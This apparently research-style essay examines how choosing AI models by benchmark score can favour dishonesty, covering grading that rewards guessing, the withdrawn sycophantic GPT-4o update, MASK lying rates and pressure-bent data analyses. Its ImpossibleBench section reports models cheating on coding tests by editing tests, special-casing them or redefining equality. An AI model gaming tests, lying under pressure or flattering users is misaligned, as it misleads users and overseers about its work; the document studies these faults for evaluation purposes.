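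A researcher who finds a correlation of −0.5 between capability and honesty among released models therefore can't interpret it without knowing how developers chose those models. If developers kept the top tenth on an equally weighted sum of the two traits, the correlation among their candidates was probably about +0.3. If they set a separate minimum for each trait, the two were already negatively correlated among the candidates.

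Prices can strengthen the effect. *How to hire smarter than the market* points out that the candidates who are best at everything go to the highest bidder, so an ordinary employer chooses from a narrow band of people who are good but not outstanding overall. A buyer with a fixed budget may face the same limit with AI models if the ones that are strong in every respect cost more. In the worked case, suppose the top 1% of the pool by the sum of capability and honesty is too expensive and the buyer can afford only the next 9%. The correlation between the two traits in that band is −0.76, compared with −0.52 for the whole top 10%.

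To find out whether a screen produced the correlation, a researcher needs to test the candidates that failed it, which usually only the developer can do.

### What the correlation means for a buyer

A correlation that comes entirely from selection does not show what would happen if a developer changed a model. In the worked example, making a released model more capable would not necessarily make it less honest, and limiting its capability might not make it more honest. To learn whether increasing capability reduces honesty, the developer would have to change the training and measure both traits before and after.

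A buyer faces a different decision, because the models are already finished. Suppose ten released models come from the top tenth of the pool in the worked case, and the buyer picks the most capable one. The table shows what the buyer can expect, in standard deviations above the average for the developers' whole pool.

| Buyer's choice among the ten | Capability | Honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at random | +1.4 | +1.4 |
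| The most capable | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| The highest sum of the two | +2.0 | +2.0 |

By taking the top scorer, the buyer gives up about 0.4 standard deviations of honesty compared with a random pick from the ten. Although selection created the correlation, it still matters to the buyer because the top scorer is likely to be less honest than the other nine. The top scorer is still likely to be far more honest than the average candidate before screening, but the buyer can choose only from the ten.

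The formula *r* × *i* predicts a slightly larger loss, about 0.5. The actual loss is smaller because capability and honesty have a curved relation among the released models. A moderately capable model had to be quite honest to pass the screen, but an extremely capable one would have passed with almost any level of honesty. Honesty therefore falls as capability rises, then levels off and begins to rise again among the most capable models.

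The correlation that matters depends on the group someone is choosing from. A company recruiting an experienced sales manager from another firm is choosing among people who have already been promoted, so it can use the raw finding that former star sellers led teams that sold less, whatever the reason. A firm deciding which of its own sellers to promote is choosing from the whole team, so it needs the estimate that corrects for selection. Similarly, a buyer needs the correlation among the models it can get, while a developer choosing a checkpoint needs the correlation among all its candidates, including those it would normally discard.

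## Scores that reward the fault itself

Some marking rules give points for a fault, which puts two traits in real conflict across the whole candidate pool. If a test gives credit for lucky guesses, the model that guesses more will tend to score higher than another model with the same knowledge. This lowers the correlation *r* between score and honesty across the pool, so a developer who picks the top scorer is more likely to get a model that guesses.

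### Right-or-wrong grading

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact. A model with a chance *p* of being right gains *p* points on average by answering and none by declining. Some possible answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so declining is never the best choice. A model that guesses at 1,000 unknown birthdays will score about three points, while one that answers "I don't know" each time will score none.

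A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing lower a model's expected score. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and no answer scores 0, then a model with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average by answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9 points, only if it is more than 90% likely. Some exams for people have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

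Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies to real users' requests out of 10. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

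*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same pattern in four leading benchmarks and distinguishes two pressures on models. One is selection, in which developers release the models that score well. The other is training with rewards that give nothing for declining to answer. Changing how a benchmark is marked would directly affect only selection, unless developers also train on that benchmark.

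OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Share of questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

A buyer who went by accuracy would choose o4-mini, gaining 2 points of accuracy but nearly three times as many errors. The two models in the table would tie with a penalty of only 0.041 points per error, and any larger penalty would reverse their order. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) re-scored published results from four groups of models and found eight pairs that change places as the penalty rises from zero to 2.3 points per error, including one that does so at 0.041 points.

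Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. When the models weren't told how answers would be marked, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When the instructions explained that only correct answers counted and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from its readiness to guess.

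GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions before the change and 1.5% after it. Its score rose, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The result also shows that a model can guess on a test that calls for guessing and still decline to answer elsewhere. A high score on a test that forces an answer is therefore weak evidence that a model bluffs in ordinary use.

The same study tested whether a developer who chose by accuracy would reject a method that reduces errors. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The error rates in the table are each model's accuracy minus its published net score (right answers minus wrong ones).

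| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

In all four cases, a developer choosing by accuracy would keep the version with more errors. The harm comes from selection alone, since both versions use the same model with the same weights.

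### How strongly guessing ties the score to honesty

The harm from selecting by accuracy in a larger pool depends on how else the models differ. Suppose the models in a pool know the answers to 40% of a test's questions on average, and each guesses on some share of the rest. If 10% of guesses are right, a model that always guesses will score 6 points more than an equally knowledgeable one that never does. If the share each model guesses on has a standard deviation of one third and is unrelated to knowledge, differences in guessing spread the scores by a standard deviation of 2 points. Luck in the choice of questions might add an error of another 2 points.

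In this example, honesty is the share of unknown questions that a model declines to answer. Its correlation with the score is −2 divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The table shows this correlation for pools with different amounts of variation in what the models know.

| Standard deviation of knowledge | Correlation of score and honesty | Expected honesty of the best of 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
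| 10 points | −0.19 | −0.4 |
| 3 points | −0.49 | −1.0 |
| 1 point | −0.67 | −1.3 |

Guessing can decide which model scores highest among variants that know about the same amount, but it matters little on a leaderboard of very different models, where knowledge mostly decides the ranking. Checkpoints from a single run probably also differ less in how often they guess, which would weaken the effect. If the standard deviation of the guessing rate were a tenth instead of a third, the correlation in the last row would be about −0.26.

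The assumption behind these figures is that knowledge and guessing are unrelated. If better training makes models both more knowledgeable and more willing to admit ignorance, score and honesty can rise together despite the marking rule.

### Accuracy and errors in recent models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 subjects and counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Each model is instructed to answer only if it is confident and is told that declining is better than answering wrongly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

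At launch in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, also had a different leader for each measure. The table gives approximate shares, some calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | −10 |
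| 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 |
| 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in the 2026 version, would give a buyer about 9 points more accuracy than Gemini 4 Carbon but over four times as many wrong answers. On the questions it did not get right, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer about 70% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The leaders on the two measures also differed in an earlier Artificial Analysis snapshot, from spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

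Choosing by accuracy gives buyers some protection against errors, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to get wrong. A model that got only 20% right would produce more errors than Claude Fable 5.1 even with a hallucination rate of 30%. Claude Fable 5.1 also had the third-highest net score, so choosing by accuracy led to a model that did well on that measure, though not to the one with the fewest errors. The net score has a weakness too, because a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in 2025.

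Jackson and colleagues found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict its knowledge or its hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 scored well on general ability but hallucinated often, and the older Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than several more capable models. This fits the calculation above, in which guessing has only a small effect on rankings when models differ widely in other ways.

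Developers have also reduced errors despite right-or-wrong grading. The best net score rose from 5 to 54 in about a year, even though the revision lowered most models' scores by removing easy questions. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. These companies were clearly working to improve more than accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update

Human approval can also reward a fault, because people often like to hear that they are right. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. It combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

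In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that the new training reward based on user ratings was too easy to raise by pleasing users. He writes that training with several rewards tends to improve the simplest one.

The A/B test before release also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' choices between pairs of replies and how they used the model. This last check therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the fault. A model could do well in the test by flattering its users, so a good result was poor evidence that the update was sound.

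The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI did not specifically ask its hands-on testers to look for it. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

Lambert estimates that a review like this covers hundreds of signals, and he thinks AI researchers are trained to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling like the testers' unease. He blames the model's flattery on mistakes in training and evaluation, though he reports that some respected people in the field believe OpenAI made it flattering on purpose. He also says the update may have been a better assistant for most uses and failed only in personal reflection and debate. An average approval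 rating could hide such a failure.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release and comment on them. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

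Training made the update sycophantic, and OpenAI then selected it for release over the version already in use because users seemed to like it. Selection may also have contributed earlier. If one of the separate changes made the model slightly more agreeable and users liked that, the change would have looked like an improvement in its own test. But we can't tell from one episode how often users prefer the more flattering of two versions.

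### Votes for agreeable answers

Arena leaderboards also rank models by approval, so they could favour the same fault. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts and then vote on the replies. Visitors who ask a question because they don't know the answer will also find it hard to mark down a confident error.

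Even a slight preference for agreeable replies could change a model's ranking. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. A model that won 53% of its contests with an equally good rival because it was more agreeable would be about 21 points ahead. The scores of the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B differed by less than that, yet other models ranked between them.

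Developers can tune a model for Chatbot Arena votes, as Meta did with Llama 4. OpenAI says that, in its experience, user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Neither example shows how honest the top-ranked models are compared with the rest. The case that arena rankings favour flattery or overconfidence therefore rests mainly on the incentives, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Passing tests by cheating

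Coding benchmarks usually run a set of automatic tests on a model's program and give credit if it passes them all. A model can sometimes pass without solving the problem, for example by editing the tests. Suppose two variants of a model can each honestly solve 70% of the tasks, and one of them also passes half of the rest by cheating. If nobody notices, that variant scores 85% and the other scores 70%.

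In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models do this by altering tasks from two coding benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result in one test to contradict the task's written description. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted another test. They told the models to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw, so any pass meant that the model had broken its instructions.

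On the one-off version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. In some of these cases, the model may have taken the altered test as a correction to the description. That cannot explain passes on the conflicting version, since no ordinary program can satisfy two contradictory tests, and GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of those tasks. On LiveCodeBench, which has simpler tasks in a single file, it cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

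The models cheated in several ways. They edited the tests, or wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. They also wrote code that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used all these methods.

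Cheating was generally more common in the more capable of the eight models. GPT-5 had the best results on the ordinary tasks and the highest cheating rate on the one-off SWE-bench tasks, so a buyer who chose by coding score would have picked the model that cheated most on those one-off tasks. But eight models from three companies are too few for a reliable correlation. The newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so more capable models do not always cheat more.

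Small changes in the instructions had a large effect, as GPT-5's results on the conflicting tasks show.

| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | Loose | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench | Strict | 1% |
| SWE-bench | Loose | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Strict, with the option to call for a human | 9% |

Performance on the ordinary LiveCodeBench tasks showed no statistically significant difference between loose and strict instructions. A developer who looked only at the ordinary score could not have known that one set of instructions led to cheating on nearly every impossible task and the other on almost none. The option to call for a human helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, so a remedy that works for one model may not work for another.

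Across the models, allowing several attempts raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the rate of cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues treat the higher pass rate as a real improvement, but some of the increase could be cheating, since the models could see and edit the tests in the ordinary tasks too.

These rates do not show how much cheating inflates published scores. The original benchmarks hide their tests from the model, and when Zhong and colleagues did the same, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Hiding the tests also lowered the models' performance on the ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented the models from editing them, though the models could still write code tailored to particular tests.

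Cheating is a bigger problem for selection when developers or customers judge a model by tests the model can see, as they often do in everyday programming. Other models reviewing the work caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks.

Some newer benchmarks give less credit for work that merely passes. According to Artificial Analysis, FrontierCode measures whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept the model's change. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, now gives no credit to a document that meets every criterion but contains a serious hallucination. On tests like these, a model gains less by cheating or inventing facts, so choosing the top scorer is less likely to favour either fault.

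## Honesty and resistance to pressure in high-scoring models

Right-or-wrong marking lowers the correlation between score and honesty, but other factors can raise it, so the overall correlation has to be measured. Researchers have measured it, or something close to it, in several pools of released models, with results from about −0.7 to above +0.8. Much of this variation comes from what each study counts as honesty and which models it includes.

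### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

A model that states a falsehood may be mistaken, or it may give the correct answer when asked in another way. Many tests that developers cite as evidence of honesty don't distinguish these cases, so a model can score better just by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what models say under pressure with what they say without it.

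Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally, three times, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no question. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model records the answer in each reply, and a program compares the answers. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief is a lie. A model with a false belief is inaccurate, but it is still honest if it sticks to that belief.

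The honesty score is the share of examples on which a model does not lie. Ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models from five families, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to score lower on honesty (Spearman's rank correlation of −0.60) and higher on accuracy (+0.87). Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's belief is correct.

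A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter objected that capable models may simply be better at playing whatever role a prompt implies. The researchers had excluded obvious fiction and role-play from the test. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the test's result in 83.6% of cases. GPT-4o could therefore usually tell that its statement was false. This doesn't settle why it made the statement, but a customer who relies on it is misled whatever the reason.

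### Three ways to count honest answers

The MASK honesty score gives credit for evasive replies and for examples on which the model has no consistent belief. A model that knows little therefore has fewer chances to lie. The smallest Llama model in the study lied on 13% of examples but was clearly honest on only 14%. A missing belief also lowers accuracy, so the scoring itself tends to make less accurate models look more honest.

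When Ren and colleagues left out examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation between honesty and computation weakened. In a stricter test, they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once. The correlation in this test disappeared when they left out such examples. The researchers are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but they are not confident that it gets worse.

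Their published results for 32 models also allow a comparison of honesty with accuracy, which is closer to what a buyer would use to choose a model. The table gives ordinary correlations between accuracy and three measures of honesty. A "clear answer" is one that the test labels either honest or a lie.

| Measure of honesty | All 32 models | 19 models below 70% accuracy | 13 models above 70% accuracy |
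| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of examples without a lie | −0.70 | −0.88 | +0.37 |
| Honest share of clear answers | −0.54 | −0.85 | +0.50 |
| Share of examples with a clearly honest answer | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.57 |

Across all the models, whether the correlation between accuracy and honesty is positive or negative depends on whether silence and evasion count as honesty. Among the 13 most accurate models, all three correlations are positive, mostly because of two Claude models that were both accurate and relatively honest. Without them, the correlations lie between 0 and +0.2.

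The top models' scores also span a narrow range, which weakens the correlation among them. If the relation behind the −0.70 correlation were linear throughout, the correlation among these 13 models would be about −0.20. A sample of 13 with a true correlation of −0.20 would show a value of +0.37 or higher only about 3% of the time. The relation therefore probably changes near the top, although two models from one company are weak evidence for this.

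The 13 most accurate models lied on 43% of examples on average, compared with 33% for the other 19. But the most accurate model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lied on 27%. The formula *r* × *i* predicts about 47% for a model with its accuracy, so a buyer who picked the top scorer would have got a far more honest model than the correlation suggests.

### Newer models on the same test

The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that few MASK results have been published for newer frontier models. The largest collection of results is Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples. Its honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% when it reasoned before answering, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 45%.

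A model's score can also depend on its settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% in its ordinary mode and 82% in its reasoning mode. More reasoning did not help o3-mini, which scored 50% at low effort and 47% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error.

The gaps between models' honesty scores remained large in 2026. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and about 45% for Code World Model. It describes Code World Model as comparable to the other models tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports raising the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 54% to 81% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. If a developer can change honesty this much without retraining the model, high capability does not determine how often a model lies. Ren and colleagues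 likewise attribute high honesty scores to design decisions and later training as well as capability.

The test may also be easier for newer models. The pressure prompts came from a search for prompts that worked on seven older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody did the same search on the newer models.

A high MASK score is also weak evidence about a model's skill at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the test on 12 models that can process images and compared the results with how often each won as the impostor in a game of social deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but were about average as impostors. The researchers call this comparison exploratory. GPT-5 also ranked last for honesty in the Amsterdam study, which measured whether models admit their limits, while MASK measures whether they contradict their own beliefs.

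Two leading models can differ just as much on broader safety scores. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports rankings from late 2025, including a risk index that averages six tests, one of them MASK. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability but ninth on the risk index, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second on capability and had the lowest risk score.

### Analyses that bend towards the user's wishes

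A model can be honest about single facts and still slant a longer piece of work. Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether a model's analysis of data changes when the user hints at a preferred result, in *Intelligence Without Integrity*. They generated price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged, and set the mergers to raise prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, with no change in three other departments. The average rise was about 4.2%. Because prices rose gradually and the data also included trends, seasonal swings and noise, a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading.

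Fourteen models received the same data with three different requests. The neutral one asked them to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Another said the user wanted to show that they do, and the third said the user wanted to show that they do not. Most models ran each request 30 times, and the Gemini models 15 times.

Allen and Peterson found that the models most accurate under the neutral request tended to change their estimates most when the user wanted to show no effect. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply. Newer models were generally more accurate but less stable. The pattern held when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops, though this changed only the story around the numbers, not their structure.

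Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model can find more ways to run an analysis and is better at inferring what the user hopes for, which gives it more scope to go along with the user. They also raise the opposite possibility, that a better analyst might be quicker to recognise that the user's wishes are irrelevant. Another possible explanation is that better models follow instructions better, since two of the requests ask the model to show a particular result. They reply that a helpful analyst could present the findings sympathetically without changing the estimates.

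Their measure of stability may exaggerate the conflict. For each department, they calculate

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

They average this over the departments and treat low compliance as high integrity. Dividing by the neutral estimate adjusts for how much further a high estimate can fall. But it can make an inaccurate model look stable, as three invented models show.

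| Invented model | Neutral estimate | Estimate under pressure | Fall in points | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate on average | 4% | 0% | 4 | 1.0 |
| Overestimates | 20% | 12% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Always finds no effect | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The overestimating model moves twice as far as the accurate one but gets a much better integrity score. The third model's estimate cannot go any lower, so its integrity score is perfect. The ratio is also unreliable in the three departments with no true effect. An accurate model's neutral estimate there should be close to zero, and dividing by it can turn a trivial change into a very large ratio.

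The accuracy measure has a related weakness. A model that reported no effect in any department would be wrong by 8, 10 and 7 points in three departments and correct in the others, for an average error of 4.2 points. A model that reported 2% everywhere would have the same average error, though 2% is roughly what a competent analysis of all departments together would find. The leading models had errors of about this size. The measure therefore mainly identifies models whose estimates are far too high or below zero, and the compliance ratio makes the former look stable.

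The leading models changed their conclusions when the data had not changed, which should worry a company that uses them for analysis. The claim that weaker models resist pressure better is less well supported. A fairer test would compare the falls in percentage points, or how often each model reversed its verdict. Allen and Peterson also marked each analysis out of nine for its methods and results. The best models lost the most marks under pressure, but they also started with the highest marks.

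The same problem affects a study of how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, then told them their answer was wrong. The models gave up a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials. According to the abstract, this kind of interaction has a larger effect on more capable models. The paper's clearest example is o3, which gave up a correct answer in 18% of trials, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1.

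But o3 started with more correct answers, and it gave up 24% of them, compared with 23% for GPT-4.1. In the study's other two pairs, from Anthropic and DeepSeek, the more accurate model gave in less. Across all six models, initial accuracy had a correlation of −0.59 with the share of correct answers given up, so the more accurate models were, if anything, harder to sway.

Six models are too few to settle the question, because a correlation of −0.59 among them is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.95 to about +0.4. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The changed answers imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points on average, but the paper reports 6.3.

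### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Scores on some safety tests rise so closely with capability that the tests are nearly capability tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check for this. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put all the benchmarks on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety test, scored so that higher means safer.

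| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | +0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA mostly test what a model knows, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it tends to behave. *Safetywashing* suggests this distinction but warns against relying on it without measuring the correlation.

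Even two measures of the same trait can correlate very differently with accuracy. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On the same set of questions, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score rises with accuracy because it rewards right answers as well as calibration.

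The models in that study are old, and developers have since worked on sycophancy, so the figures may no longer hold. The method is still useful to a buyer who sees that high-scoring models also do well on a truthfulness test. If the test mostly measures knowledge, the result is not evidence that those models resist pressure to lie or flatter.

### Model families and small samples

Models from one company are not independent pieces of evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) illustrates this. The study tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented people and places, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and documents with the answer blacked out. Its honesty score combines how often a model declines or hedges, how often it avoids stating a falsehood outright, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy when it does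 answer.

Honesty scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. To find out whether capability explained the range, the researchers also asked 259 questions whose answers were in a document supplied to the model. The models got 99.2% of these right, and none made more than five errors. Because capability barely varied on this test, the researchers rightly declined to report a correlation. The test therefore shows only that the less honest models could read an answer in front of them. A harder test of capability might correlate positively or negatively with honesty.

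The four Claude models took the top four places. They include the old and small Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 0.78, well above DeepSeek V4 at 0.59. Whether a model is a Claude accounts for about 87% of the variance in the 14 scores. If a researcher compared these scores with scores on a capability test, the result would depend heavily on where one company's models fell.

Some of the Claude models' advantage may come from the automatic marking. Şenol and colleagues had people label a sample of 560 answers and found that the software's errors in judging restraint favoured the Claude models by about 12 points. But the same four models also came top with the human labels.

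How honesty changes from older to newer models varies by model family and by test. In all four pairs of older and newer models that Şenol and colleagues could compare, the newer one was more honest, by an average of 0.05. Four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. In the Amsterdam study, the recent Mistral Large 3 had an honesty score of 0.21, about half the 0.41 of the earlier Mistral Small 24B. A correlation measured on one year's models may therefore not hold for the next year's.

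Looking only at the best models can also change whether honesty rises or falls with score, and studies differ on the direction of the change. In the MASK results, honesty fell as accuracy rose among the weaker models but not among the strongest. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Reasoning and truthfulness were negatively correlated below a certain scale and rose together above it. Samson and colleagues found the reverse in Amsterdam, where honesty rose slightly with factuality across the whole pool but dropped among the newest and most factual models.

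Samples of this size are also too small to measure a modest correlation. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with reasonable confidence takes about 85 independent models, and more if some come from the same family. Developers' choices about which models to release may also have lowered the correlation among the models that outsiders can test.

None of these correlations is a good guide for a developer choosing among 27 variants of one model, because they mostly reflect differences between companies, which are irrelevant to that choice.

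## Robustness and trainability of checkpoints with similar scores

Checkpoints from one training effort often have nearly equal scores but may differ in robustness (how well a model performs under conditions unlike those in its training data) and trainability (how much a later stage of training improves it). A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest score usually doesn't measure either trait.

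### Runs that tie on the test set

A number called the random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same models many times and changed only the seed. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Such models can behave very differently on other data, and developers cannot tell from the test score how their own model will behave there.

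In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier (ResNet-50) 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then tested all 50 versions on ordinary photographs and on heavily altered copies.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
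| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The runs had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than ten times as much. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the altered ones, and the uncertainty range for each correlation included zero. If the true correlation is zero, *r* × *i* is also zero, and the run with the best ordinary score would on average get 19.7% of the pixelated photographs right. The best of the 50 runs on pixelated photographs would get about 25% right. Choosing that run instead would lower ordinary accuracy by about 0.2 points.

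Even that 0.2 points may be mostly chance. D'Amour and colleagues found little sign that the runs differed on ordinary photographs by more than randomly scattered errors would produce. On a separate set of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual settings, the differences were too large to be chance.

They found the same pattern in BERT, an early language model. They trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions got between 96.0% and 96.5% right on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on sentences where the wording settles the answer but a stereotype about men's and women's jobs could mislead the model. For each version, they calculated how closely its gender associations for different jobs matched the actual share of women in those jobs. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions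 relied on the stereotype much more than others. Test accuracy was almost unrelated to this reliance (a rank correlation of 0.08).

With underspecification, the pool correlation between score and robustness is close to zero, so choosing by score leaves robustness to chance. The correlation is negative when the score conflicts with good behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped the classifier on test images from the same source, so choosing by score would favour models that used them.

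### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

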